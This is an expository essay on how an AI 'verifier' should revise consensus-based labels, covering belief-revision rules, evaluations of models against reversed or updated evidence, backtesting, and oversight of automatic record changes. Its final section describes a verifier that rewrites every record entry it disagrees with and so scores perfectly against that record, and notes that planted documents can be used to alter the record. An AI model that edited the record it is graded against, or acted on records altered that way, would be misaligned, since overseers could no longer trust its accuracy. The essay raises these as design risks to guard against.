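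Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, dealt with this by putting conditions on the ranking itself. Their ranking orders possibilities, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, from most to least plausible. The verifier accepts whatever is true in all the top-ranked possibilities. (An entrenchment ordering contains much the same information, since a claim is well entrenched if every possibility in which it is false ranks low.) When an input arrives, the new ranking must meet four conditions:

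1. Possibilities that fit the input keep their order relative to each other.
2. Possibilities that conflict with the input keep their order relative to each other.
3. If a possibility that fits the input ranked above one that conflicts with it, it still does.
4. If a possibility that fits the input ranked at least as high as one that conflicts with it, it still does.

An input can therefore only raise the possibilities that fit it relative to those that don't. The conditions don't determine how far to raise them. Aravanis et al. (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, also found that the conditions conflict with Parikh's condition, which protects claims on unrelated subjects.

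### Three rules applied to the ulcer claims

Suppose a verifier considers four possibilities:

- A: bacteria live in the stomach, and acid alone causes ulcers.
- B: bacteria live in the stomach, and acid alone does not cause ulcers.
- C: the stomach is sterile, and acid alone causes ulcers.
- D: the stomach is sterile, and acid alone does not cause ulcers.

B is true, but the verifier starts with all four tied. It then accepts two false inputs, followed by two that correct them.

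Conditioning deletes every possibility that the input excludes. Lexicographic revision deletes nothing but ranks every possibility that fits the input above every one that doesn't. Minimal revision, also called natural revision, moves to the top only the best-ranked possibilities that fit the input. Lexicographic and minimal revision otherwise keep the old order and satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's conditions. The table lists possibilities from best to worst, with an equals sign for a tie.

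| Input | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone causes ulcers | A = C | A = C, B = D | A = C, B = D |
| The stomach is sterile | C | C, D, A, B | C, A, B = D |
| Bacteria live in the stomach | none left | A, B, C, D | A, C, B = D |
| Acid alone does not cause ulcers | none left | B, D, A, C | B = D, A, C |

Conditioning deletes the truth at the first input and can never restore it. Lexicographic revision correctly ends with B ranked first. Minimal revision ends with B and D tied, so the verifier no longer accepts that bacteria live in the stomach, although no later input contradicted that claim. Repeating the last input won't break the tie, because B and D both fit it.

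After the third input, lexicographic and minimal revision both rank A alone at the top, so the two verifiers accept exactly the same claims. The rest of their rankings differ, so they respond differently to the fourth input. A theory of repeated revision therefore can't be stated in terms of belief sets alone.

Restrained revision, which *Iterated belief revision* (2025) places between the other two, can do even worse on this sequence. It moves the best-fitting possibilities to the top and also uses each input to break ties among the rest. The second input breaks the tie between B and D in favour of D, and no later input reverses this, so the verifier ends up confident that the stomach is sterile.

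*Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011) connects the choice of rule to trust in the source. Conditioning suits a source that can't be wrong, lexicographic revision suits a fallible source that the reasoner strongly trusts, and minimal revision suits a source that the reasoner barely believes. Under minimal revision, someone who accepts a rumour will give it up as soon as another surprise forces a change. A developer might reasonably treat a rumour this way, but not a replicated laboratory result.

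### What each rule can learn from true observations

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) examines how well the three rules find the truth in the long run. In its basic setting, exactly one possibility is actual, and there are either finitely many possibilities or as many as there are whole numbers. Observations arrive one at a time, all of them are true, and every observable truth arrives eventually. A problem is learnable if some method is sure to settle on the actual possibility after finitely many observations, whichever possibility that is. The method doesn't have to indicate when it has settled.

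Baltag and colleagues proved that conditioning and lexicographic revision can each solve every learnable problem, given a suitable starting ranking, and that minimal revision can't. When the observations are true, conditioning and lexicographic revision reach the same conclusions, because lexicographic revision moves down the same possibilities that conditioning deletes.

Their counterexample to minimal revision uses only three possibilities. Suppose a sample contains bacterial species X, species Y or both, and a test can detect a species but can't prove that it is absent. If the sample contains only X, every result will also fit "both". To settle on "X only", the verifier must therefore rank it above "both" from the start, and the same applies to "Y only". Conditioning succeeds with this ranking. If both species are present, finding X deletes "Y only" and finding Y deletes "X only", which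 leaves only "both". Under minimal revision, finding X puts "X only" on top and finding Y puts "Y only" on top, so "both" never reaches the top, however many correct results arrive.

Some revision rules can solve certain problems only if they start from a ranking with no best possibility. Suppose a verifier has to identify a whole number from true statements of the form "it is at most 50". If it starts out favouring 7 and the answer is 12, no true statement will contradict 7. It needs to favour the largest number that the statements still allow, so before the first statement, when every number is allowed, it can have no favourite. Baltag and colleagues proved that if a rule keeps its conclusion whenever a new observation agrees with it, and always starts from a ranking with a best possibility, then there are learnable problems it can't solve.

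This difficulty disappears if the verifier can also observe that a claim is false. Conditioning and lexicographic revision then succeed from any starting ranking that lists the possibilities as first, second, third and so on. A developer should therefore collect negative results as well as positive ones. A verifier given only reports of detected bacteria could never learn from observation alone that a species was absent.

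Kevin Kelly had found related problems in the 1990s while studying a different task, predicting the rest of an endless sequence of data from its beginning. In *The Learning Power of Belief Revision*, he compared several proposed rules for revising beliefs and found that their ability to reach the truth depended sharply on their details. Under some strict forms of minimal change, a reasoner must forget past data to predict future data correctly, a problem Kelly called inductive amnesia.

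### When minimal revision still works

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, reply that minimal revision succeeds in many ordinary cases. If all observations are true and every observable truth eventually arrives, it can solve any problem that meets one of these conditions:

- Each possibility has a finite set of true observations that together fit no other possibility.
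- There are finitely many possibilities, and for any two of them, each allows some observation that the other rules out.
- There are finitely many possibilities, and whenever a claim is observable, so is its negation.

Any problem that meets the third condition also meets the second, and any that meets the second also meets the first. The ulcer example meets all three. The species example meets none, because every observation true of "X only" is also true of "both". Minimal revision can also solve some problems outside these classes, and nobody has yet characterised all the problems it can solve.

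The proof starts with every possibility tied, so the verifier effectively waits until the observations have ruled out all but one. Other starting rankings sometimes work too, and Baccini and colleagues give an exact test for problems with finitely many possibilities. For each possibility, some true observation must place it among the best-ranked possibilities that fit that observation. If a rival is tied with it there, another true observation must rule out the rival and still leave the possibility among the best-ranked that fit. In the ulcer example, only a complete tie passes this test.

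That is a serious limitation for a verifier trained on consensus labels, which starts out favouring the consensus. Suppose it ranks C first, as doctors in 1980 would have, with the other three tied below, but the truth is A, so the doctors were wrong about bacteria and right about acid. The verifier first receives the true input "acid alone causes ulcers". It already accepts this, so nothing changes. From then on it receives only "bacteria live in the stomach", which moves A and B to the top together. The verifier then no longer accepts the claim about acid, even though the claim is true and an observation had confirmed it. Minimal revision does not record inputs that the verifier already accepts, so confirming a claim ten times does not make it any more likely to survive later revisions.

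Comments about a verifier's own beliefs cause another problem. Baltag and Smets describe a pollster, Charles, who thinks that Mary will probably vote Democrat, and that if she doesn't, she won't vote at all. She will actually vote Republican. He keeps hearing a true statement: "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." Under minimal revision, he first concludes that she won't vote. When he hears the statement again, he goes back to thinking she will vote Democrat, and he alternates between these two mistakes forever. Under lexicographic revision, he would reach the right answer the second time he heard it. The positive results of Baccini and colleagues don't cover statements like this, whose truth changes with the reasoner's beliefs. A verifier may often receive such statements from users who tell it that its last verdict was wrong.

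### Errors that are later corrected

The results so far assume that observations are nearly always true, but consensus labels are less reliable. Baltag and colleagues also studied data with errors, for problems in which every observable claim has an observable negation. They assumed that the data contain only finitely many errors, that a later observation corrects each one, and that every observable truth eventually appears. Under these conditions, lexicographic revision can still solve every learnable problem, but conditioning and minimal revision can't solve them all. The ulcer sequence is the one Baccini and colleagues use to show that minimal revision can fail in this setting even with only four possibilities.

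| Data | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true, any learnable problem | succeeds | succeeds | can fail |
| All true, finitely many possibilities, negations observable | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Finitely many errors, all corrected, negations observable | can fail | succeeds | can fail |

"Succeeds" here means that some suitable starting ranking exists for every learnable problem of that kind.

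Lexicographic revision recovers because, once the verifier accepts a claim's negation, its ranking is the same as if it had never accepted the claim, whatever other inputs came in between. In the ulcer example, a verifier that received only the last two inputs would also have ended with the ranking B, D, A, C.

This gives developers a simple way to apply the rule, at least when all possibilities start out tied. The verifier can store a dated list of the inputs it has accepted and read it from newest to oldest, keeping each input that is consistent with those it has already kept. It then doesn't need to store a ranking of every possibility, which would be enormous for even a hundred claims. For the ulcer claims, it would keep the last two inputs and skip the first two. The skipped inputs stay on the list and can count again if someone withdraws the correction.

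However, the guarantee is only that the verifier will reach the truth after some finite number of inputs, with no limit on how many. The verifier may never know that it has reached the truth, and one that its developer replaces after five years could be wrong for all five. The guarantee also assumes that every error gets corrected, but shared errors tend to go uncorrected because nobody notices them. If the last input on a question is false, lexicographic revision accepts it.

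A verifier that always follows the latest label also performs poorly if errors never stop. Suppose labellers repeatedly judge the same claim, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. This verifier will be wrong 2% of the time forever, while one that follows the majority will almost certainly settle on the right answer. If a shared mistake leads 60% of labellers to the wrong answer, neither rule is acceptable, because the first verifier will be wrong 60% of the time and the second will settle on the wrong answer.

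Lexicographic revision is therefore better suited to checked inputs than to raw labels. Even then, it ranks inputs by recency, not by the strength of their evidence. A developer could instead rank them by independent support and use dates only to break ties. This seems safer against a forged report, but Baltag and colleagues' guarantee would no longer apply. Ranking by support would make sense only if corrections usually gain better support than the errors they replace, as they did for ulcers.

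Conditioning is still safe if the developer words the input cautiously, for example as "a 1954 study found no resident bacteria" instead of "the stomach is sterile", and if the remaining possibilities include the study being wrong.

### Deleting rejected claims from the training data

Removing every rejected claim from the training data is similar to conditioning on an input that may be false. Suppose that in 1980 a developer had deleted all reports of bacteria in the stomach because doctors considered the bacteria contamination. A verifier trained on the remaining data would have had less evidence for Warren and Marshall's results in 1984, and the developer would have had no earlier reports to compare with them. If the verifier had then helped choose the next training set, it might have removed the new results too.

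The comparison isn't exact, because deleting a text doesn't rule out the hypothesis it describes. The verifier might have learned about stomach bacteria elsewhere, and it can still learn from new examples. So the damage is less permanent than in the formal model, though it can be hard to detect once the evidence is missing.

Keeping the claim and changing its label is closer to lexicographic revision, which ranks a rejected possibility lower without removing it. Relabeling also worked better than deletion when Nahum and colleagues cleaned their training data, which contained many errors. The developer should keep the old label too, in case the correction is wrong. The developer has good reasons to leave some material, such as duplicates and forged reports, out of training, but can still archive it.

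### How far the analogy holds for neural networks

Most verifiers are neural networks, which don't contain an explicit ranking of possibilities. Aravanis (2025) shows in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that lexicographic revision can still describe how a simple kind of network changes during training. In these networks, signals pass only from inputs to outputs, and every input and output is 0 or 1.

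Each output of such a network can stand for a logical sentence. If an output is 1 only when inputs x and y are both 1, it stands for "x and y". Suppose training changes the network so that the output is also 1 when x is 1 and y is 0. The output now stands for just "x", so training has removed y, as in a contraction. Aravanis treats training as a long series of small changes like this one, and models them with lexicographic revision and a related method of contraction, both compatible with Darwiche and Pearl's approach. His earlier model used the crude AGM method in which a single conflict also removes unrelated claims.

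Aravanis describes training rather than directing it, choosing revisions to match the changes the network makes, so the revisions need not correspond to anything a labeller told the network. But Baltag and colleagues' guarantee concerns a reasoner that receives observations of the world and applies the rule to each one. Lexicographic revision can therefore describe a network's training even if that training doesn't lead to the truth.

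Schwind and colleagues, whose work Aravanis discusses, have come closer to using belief revision as a training method. They built a learning system from improvement operators, which move a reasoner gradually towards an input instead of making it accept the input at once. This gradual movement makes the system more tolerant of errors. The system performed competitively with standard methods at sorting examples into two classes.

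A language model used as a verifier is further from the formal theory. It returns a probability, and one round of training on a label usually doesn't make it accept that label, so it doesn't satisfy Success. Wilson and colleagues found that a single label has very little effect in ordinary training. Training also tends to average labels, whereas lexicographic revision follows the latest one. If a claim has thirty old labels of "false" and one new label of "true", lexicographic revision accepts the claim. A network that trains on all 31 labels in random order, with no other information about the claim, will move towards a probability of 1/31, or about 3%.

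A developer who wants a correction to take effect therefore has to replace the labels it overrules, or at least give the correction much more weight in training. Later training can also undo the correction, because networks often lose some of what they learned when they train on new material. The developer should keep a list of past corrections and check after each round of training that the verifier still gets them right.

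## Testing whether the verifier follows evidence against its labels

A verifier can match a label by using the evidence or by recalling a memorized answer, and an ordinary test scores both the same. A developer can tell which it did by changing the evidence, because a verifier that relies on memory will keep giving the same answer.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence*, Zhang and Li (2026) tried this on AI agents that write and run code to analyse biological data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions, each with measurements of gene activity in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the data support it.

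The researchers made three altered copies of the data for each question. In the first, they shuffled the cells and genes, which should change nothing. In the second, they removed the evidence, in this case by deleting PECAM1. In the third, they reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

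Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds correctly when the evidence is removed or reversed. When it is removed, the agent must change its answer or state that the data can't settle the question. When it is reversed, the agent must give the answer the reversed data support. All 16 runs on the PECAM1 question were correct with the original data. Five followed the reversed data, and three, all among those five, reported that deleting the gene left the question open. Evidence-grounded accuracy was therefore 3/16, or 19%. One agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it as "the only option left".

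Across all 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. They followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
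| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate model, did best on the new measure. Part of its lead came from cases where the evidence was gone and it changed its answer without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires agents to report missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

The agents were mostly able to read the reversed data. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents' prior knowledge of the genes had apparently interfered with their use of the data.

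Some of that competition is reasonable. PECAM1 is a standard marker of endothelial cells, so a biologist who opened a file with PAX7 in its place would suspect a labelling mistake. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Both findings weaken the objection, but their measure would still give no credit to an agent that kept the old answer and explained why the file looked wrong. It also penalises agents that sensibly reach the answer by elimination. The other three options in the PECAM1 question are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent could work out the answer even with PECAM1 deleted.

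If a verifier returns probabilities, the developer should check that its score moves in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. For example, reversed data that are ten times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true should lower a score of 99% only to about 91%. A test that required a change of verdict would wrongly count this as a failure.

A developer who grades altered cases against the old consensus labels would reward the verifier for ignoring the evidence. When Zhang and Li had an AI judge grade the agents' work against the original answer key, runs that followed the reversed evidence outscored runs that ignored it in only about 12% of comparisons. This rose to 83% when the judge was told that matching the key was not enough.

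### Medical advice that really changed

Testing a verifier on altered data shows whether it responds to evidence, but the reversed findings are false. MedChangeQA instead uses real changes in medicine, with 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict changed. Vladika and colleagues asked eight language models these questions without giving them any documents, and the models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time.

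That is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it sounds, because a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would choose the outdated one a third of the time. The models did about as badly at matching the newest verdicts, which suggests that they contained little knowledge about these questions, outdated or current. Where the outdated verdict was "not enough information", a model that chose it was only giving the cautious answer.

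The full set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence of a problem. Five of the models scored lower on average for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. One likely reason is that older reviews have had longer to spread. Their titles appear more often than those of recent reviews in the published training text of the model OLMo 2. A verifier may therefore have been trained on many more texts that state a superseded conclusion than texts that state its replacement.

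Because the models received no evidence, the test measures what they had memorised. To test revision, a developer could give a verifier the evidence from the earlier review, record its score, then add the later evidence and see whether the score changes. The developer should report results separately for the 115 questions whose labels switched between "supported" and "refuted".

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, did give models new evidence. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. A model writes its own recommendation after seeing the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline, the old recommendation alone, or neither. In 90.2% of cases with the new evidence, the recommendation written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model,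 was closer in wording to the new recommendation than the old one was.

The researchers then had GPT-5 judge each answer written with the new evidence on whether it reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
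| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Keeping outdated advice explains little of the shortfall. Qwen3-4B missed part of the change in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated advice in only 5.9%. More often, it left out a condition or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated advice to 4.3% and made slightly more answers correct, but the share that included the whole change stayed about the same. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

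ChronoEvo has two weaknesses as a test for verifiers. GPT-5 extracted the changes, checked them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage, although the clinicians found a similar gap. More importantly, a new guideline is itself a consensus. A model that does well on ChronoEvo can follow experts who have changed their minds, which is useful, but it might not have questioned the old advice before they did. To test whether it would have, a developer would need to give it the trials that led to the new guideline without the guideline itself.

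Models also apply revisions incompletely in physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave three frontier models everyday descriptions of worlds with different laws. The models had to infer the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 under Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. There they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but often got the amount wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed their errors at least two thirds of the time. A verifier could accept a new claim and still score related claims by the old theory, so a test should also include some claims that follow from each revision.

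### Past revolutions with the names removed

The history of science offers larger changes of opinion to test on, but a modern model has been trained on accounts of how they ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much this matters. An open model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was given three historical episodes and two invented ones, each 12 times under three conditions: with the ordinary names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

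| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinning | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The drop from 87% to 48% suggests that the model was recalling the famous cases rather than judging them. The quasicrystal result fits this well, since the model was always right when the name was included and no better than chance when it was removed. Accuracy on relativity probably held up after the case was disguised because the formula is recognisable whatever symbols are used.

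But accuracy fell even further, from 83% to 25%, on the invented episodes, which no history book describes. This is evidence against recall as the whole explanation. Meaningful names help a reader follow an argument, so replacing them can make a problem harder as well as less familiar. Zhang and Li's test with renamed genes is cleaner, because accuracy with the original data hardly changed. There were also only five episodes, and showing one episode 12 times mostly measures how consistent the model is on that episode.

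A developer who disguises historical cases should therefore disguise some invented ones too. If accuracy falls equally on both, the disguise probably made the task harder. If it falls only on the historical cases, the verifier was more likely relying on recall when it judged the undisguised versions.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to prevent recall is to use a model whose training data doesn't mention the outcome. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A verifier would only have to judge a proposed theory, which is easier.

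*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1931. The researchers gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how probable the wording was according to the model. The wording was less probable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. The researchers also tested whether models trained on such text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting letters and wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a real but very small step beyond the training text.

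Luo and colleagues tested their 1913 model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise in surprise after its cutoff. They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events that a modern model knew. The better version of the 1913 model gave the right year and some other correct information for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for Talkie. For later events, the figures were 0.1% for the 1913 model and zero for Talkie.

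These low figures are reassuring, but less so for the 1913 model. It recalls so few of the events its training data should cover that the data could also include many later events without this showing in its answers. When the right year wasn't required, the two models gave some correct information about 0.6% and 0.9% of later events.

Later text can get into the training data in several ways. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so volumes published decades later can pass a date filter. Luo and colleagues traced what their model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a source. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some newer software for reading scanned pages inserts modern facts. An earlier version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details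 of the Second World War and the United Nations.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation is another risk, because developers usually do it with examples or grades from modern models. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in the style of modern web lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited every answer in their training examples to words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

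Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, to test how far a model can get towards relativity from earlier physics. In Luo and colleagues' test, it recalled 5.6% of the events before its 1900 cutoff. That cutoff is five years before Einstein published special relativity, but the model's conversational training used answers that modern language models had written freely, so if it suggested something like relativity, nobody could be sure that the idea came only from nineteenth-century physics.

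All these models are also weak by current standards. On a set of easy school science questions, the 1913 model scored 43.3% and Talkie scored 55.8%, while a modern model with four billion parameters scored 77.4%. If the 1913 model didn't respond to the evidence for continental drift, the cause might be poor reasoning rather than a bias toward the consensus. A success would be more informative, provided the developer could rule out a leak.

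### A backtest on 200 claims

Suppose a developer backtests the verifier on 200 claims that specialists accepted at various dates. Specialists later rejected 20 of them. For each claim, the developer supplies only the evidence available at the time, including any anomalies. The verifier flags 24 claims as probably wrong.

| | Later overturned | Still accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 12 | 24 |
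| Not flagged | 8 | 168 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The verifier flags 12 of the 20 claims whose consensus labels were wrong (60%) and 12 of the 180 whose labels were right (6.7%), so half of its flags are correct. Reversing the label on every flagged claim would leave 20 errors, 8 that the verifier missed and 12 that it introduced. Keeping every label would also leave 20 errors, so the flags are useful for choosing which claims to check but not for changing verdicts automatically.

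In a field where only 2% of claims were false, a verifier with the same error rates would be right only about 16% of the time when it flagged a claim.

The 60% is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 overturned claims. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A developer comparing two verifiers will need many more cases unless their rates differ greatly.

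The 180 sound claims need to include some that survived a serious challenge, such as the claims that HIV causes AIDS and that palladium electrodes don't produce fusion in a glass of heavy water. Suppose 30 of them did, and all 20 overturned claims had serious critics by the test date. A verifier that sided with every serious critic would catch all 20 overturned claims but wrongly flag those 30. If the developer had left those 30 claims out, the same verifier would have got a perfect score.

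Including failed dissents also shows which claims a better verifier gets wrong. Suppose 10 of its 12 false alarms were among the 30 sound claims that had serious critics. It would then have wrongly flagged 33% of those claims, but only about 1% of the other 150. The overall rate of 6.7% doesn't show this difference, which matters because people are most likely to consult a verifier about disputed claims.

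The later outcome is an imperfect guide to what the verifier should have concluded at the time. In 1930 the evidence didn't justify confidence that continents move, so a verifier that rated drift as certainly true would have been right by luck. Scoring the verifier's probabilities by their squared error over many claims helps, because it penalizes unjustified confidence on average. Testing each claim at several dates also helps. For quasicrystals, a good verifier might give the new structure a substantial probability in 1984 and a high one by about 1988, and a verifier that already gave it a high probability in 1982 would be suspect.

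A backtest on a modern model should use disguised cases or claims overturned after the model's training ended. The developer can also record the verifier's scores today and wait to see which conclusions change. Later findings can't influence those scores, but this method is slow. If 4% of conclusions change when reviewers update them, as in one of the Cochrane samples, the developer would need about 500 updated reviews to collect 20 changes.

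### Changes of mind that can be predicted

Another test, which needs no answer key, is whether the verifier's average revision is predictable. If it gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, but its estimate can be expected to average 80% after the next piece of evidence, it should already give 80%. A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but the expected rises and falls in its estimate should cancel out. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

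He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a measurement. They record a model's probability at the start and the end of some reasoning, for many questions, and fit the line

change = M × starting probability + constant.

For a rational reasoner, M should be about zero. A positive M means the model tends to become more confident in claims it already favoured and less confident in those it doubted, as in confirmation bias. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.9 will gain 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1.

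The researchers tested six models on forecasts, disputed opinions and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. In forecasting, setups with M further from zero also made less accurate predictions. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The test concerned their own reasoning more than new outside evidence, so it mainly shows that a model's reasoning can strengthen a view it already holds.

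*DERELAB* (2026) gave models reasoning problems with updates that contradicted the models' earlier conclusions. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, although letting one model think for longer reduced the bias.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments in areas such as protein design and catalysis, then choose again after seeing the results. The models made the opposite error with this experimental data, giving it too much weight relative to their prior beliefs. The first results had the largest effect.

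Akke and colleagues also corrected for errors in measuring the models' beliefs. If researchers overestimate a starting probability, they will underestimate the change that follows, so random errors make a rational model appear to overreact. Independent errors shift M by −σ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the spread of the true starting probabilities and σ is the spread of the errors. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, a perfectly rational model would score −0.2. The models still overreacted after the correction. These errors can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores either, because they lower M.

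A verifier can also pass this test by ignoring all evidence, because its scores never change and M is exactly zero. If a developer tests only accepted claims that were later overturned, a good verifier's scores will keep falling and the changes will look predictable, so the sample needs the same mix of sound and false claims that the verifier checks in use. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that a small model's answers drifted when it answered the same question repeatedly, mostly in the first few rounds. A developer can measure this drift by running the verifier again with no new evidence.

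A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* found that training a model to do better on one measure of truth-seeking did not improve, or worsened, its results on a different measure about half the time. A developer should therefore run the altered-evidence test, the backtest and the predictability test separately, and keep the test cases out of training.

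## Deciding who may change the record, and keeping feedback from preserving errors

A verifier can do well on all these tests and still need limits on what it does when it disagrees with the record. Its developer could let it report only the consensus, report the consensus beside its own estimate, propose revisions to a group of people, or change the record automatically. Each option can fail in a different way and is open to a different kind of manipulation.

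### Four grants of authority

A verifier that only reports the consensus will be late with corrections. Six years passed between Marshall's 1988 ulcer trial and the official recommendation of antibiotics, and during that time such a verifier could have kept telling patients that acid caused their ulcers. A developer can measure this delay by comparing the date of the strongest new evidence with the date the verdict changed. The developer also has to choose which body's consensus counts, and anyone who controls that body controls the verdict. In South Africa around 2000, a verifier that followed the government rather than virologists would have treated the cause of AIDS as an open question.

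Showing a separate estimate of what the evidence supports would shorten the delay. In 1989 an entry might have stated that most doctors rejected the bacterial theory of ulcers but that the published trials made it 80% likely. The main risk is that a verifier trained on consensus labels may produce the consensus twice. A sign of this would be that the two figures hardly ever differed, even in backtests on consensus claims that were later overturned. People can also misuse a real difference. A campaigner could circulate "30% likely" as an endorsement, or publish many weak papers to push the figure up, much as ten fringe physics papers were enough to mislead the customised ChatGPT that Collins and colleagues tested. Readers could at least still compare the estimate with the consensus.

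If the verifier proposes revisions to a human panel, the panel may be unable to keep up. In the earlier screening example with 2% of claims false, the verifier flagged 23,800 claims out of a million. A panel that settled 20 a day would need 1,190 working days, or nearly five years. Under that pressure, its members may start approving proposals without reading them. The developer can check for this by planting proposals known to be wrong and counting how many the panel approves. An opponent of a correction could delay it by flooding the queue with other disputes, and a panel member with a stake in the old claim could put off deciding.

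Automatic changes remove the queue, but they remove the developer's usual way of detecting mistakes too. If the developer measures accuracy by agreement with the record, a verifier that rewrites every entry it disagrees with will score 100%. The developer therefore needs a set of independently checked answers that the verifier can't edit. A burst of changes after a few new documents arrive, or entries that change back and forth, are also warning signs of mistakes. Anyone who can get documents into the verifier's sources can try to change the record, and the change may reach thousands of readers before a person reviews it. The risk is much lower for clerical changes, such as marking a paper as retracted once its journal has retracted it.

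### What AI companies and their critics propose

*Truthful AI* proposed two kinds of institution to judge whether AI systems tell the truth. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. They would look for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. By this standard, an AI that blamed ulcers on acid alone would have been negligent in 2000 but not in 1980.

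This standard sensibly allows for honest mistakes, but it works poorly for shared errors because it judges an AI by what its contemporaries could have recognised. If they all learned from the same mistaken labels, perhaps none of them could have recognised the error, so an adjudicator would have no reason to call any of them negligent.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al.) warns that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda, and that accepted truth could become fixed by accident. It recommends leaving AI systems free to state unpopular views and not tying adjudicators closely to precedent.

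Joe Collman, whose critique argued that people can measure only credibility, doubts that such protections would hold. He worries most about "cherished illusions", false beliefs that nearly everyone shares and badly wants to keep. If 95% of people hold such a belief and one company's AI correctly denies it, Collman expects the company to give in to the public outcry and standards committees to learn to avoid very unpopular truths. The error could then spread, because an AI that has to be consistent must adjust its other answers to support the false one. Collman gives no evidence of how often this would happen, but his argument applies to all four grants, since a company that won't let its verifier change an unpopular entry may not let it display an unpopular estimate either.

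He also points out that caution can mislead. If a system known for expertise reports that it has "no idea" about a claim but that the consensus accepts it, users may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the consensus. A verifier restricted to reporting the consensus should therefore make clear that the restriction applies to every claim, so that users don't mistake it for doubt about a particular one.

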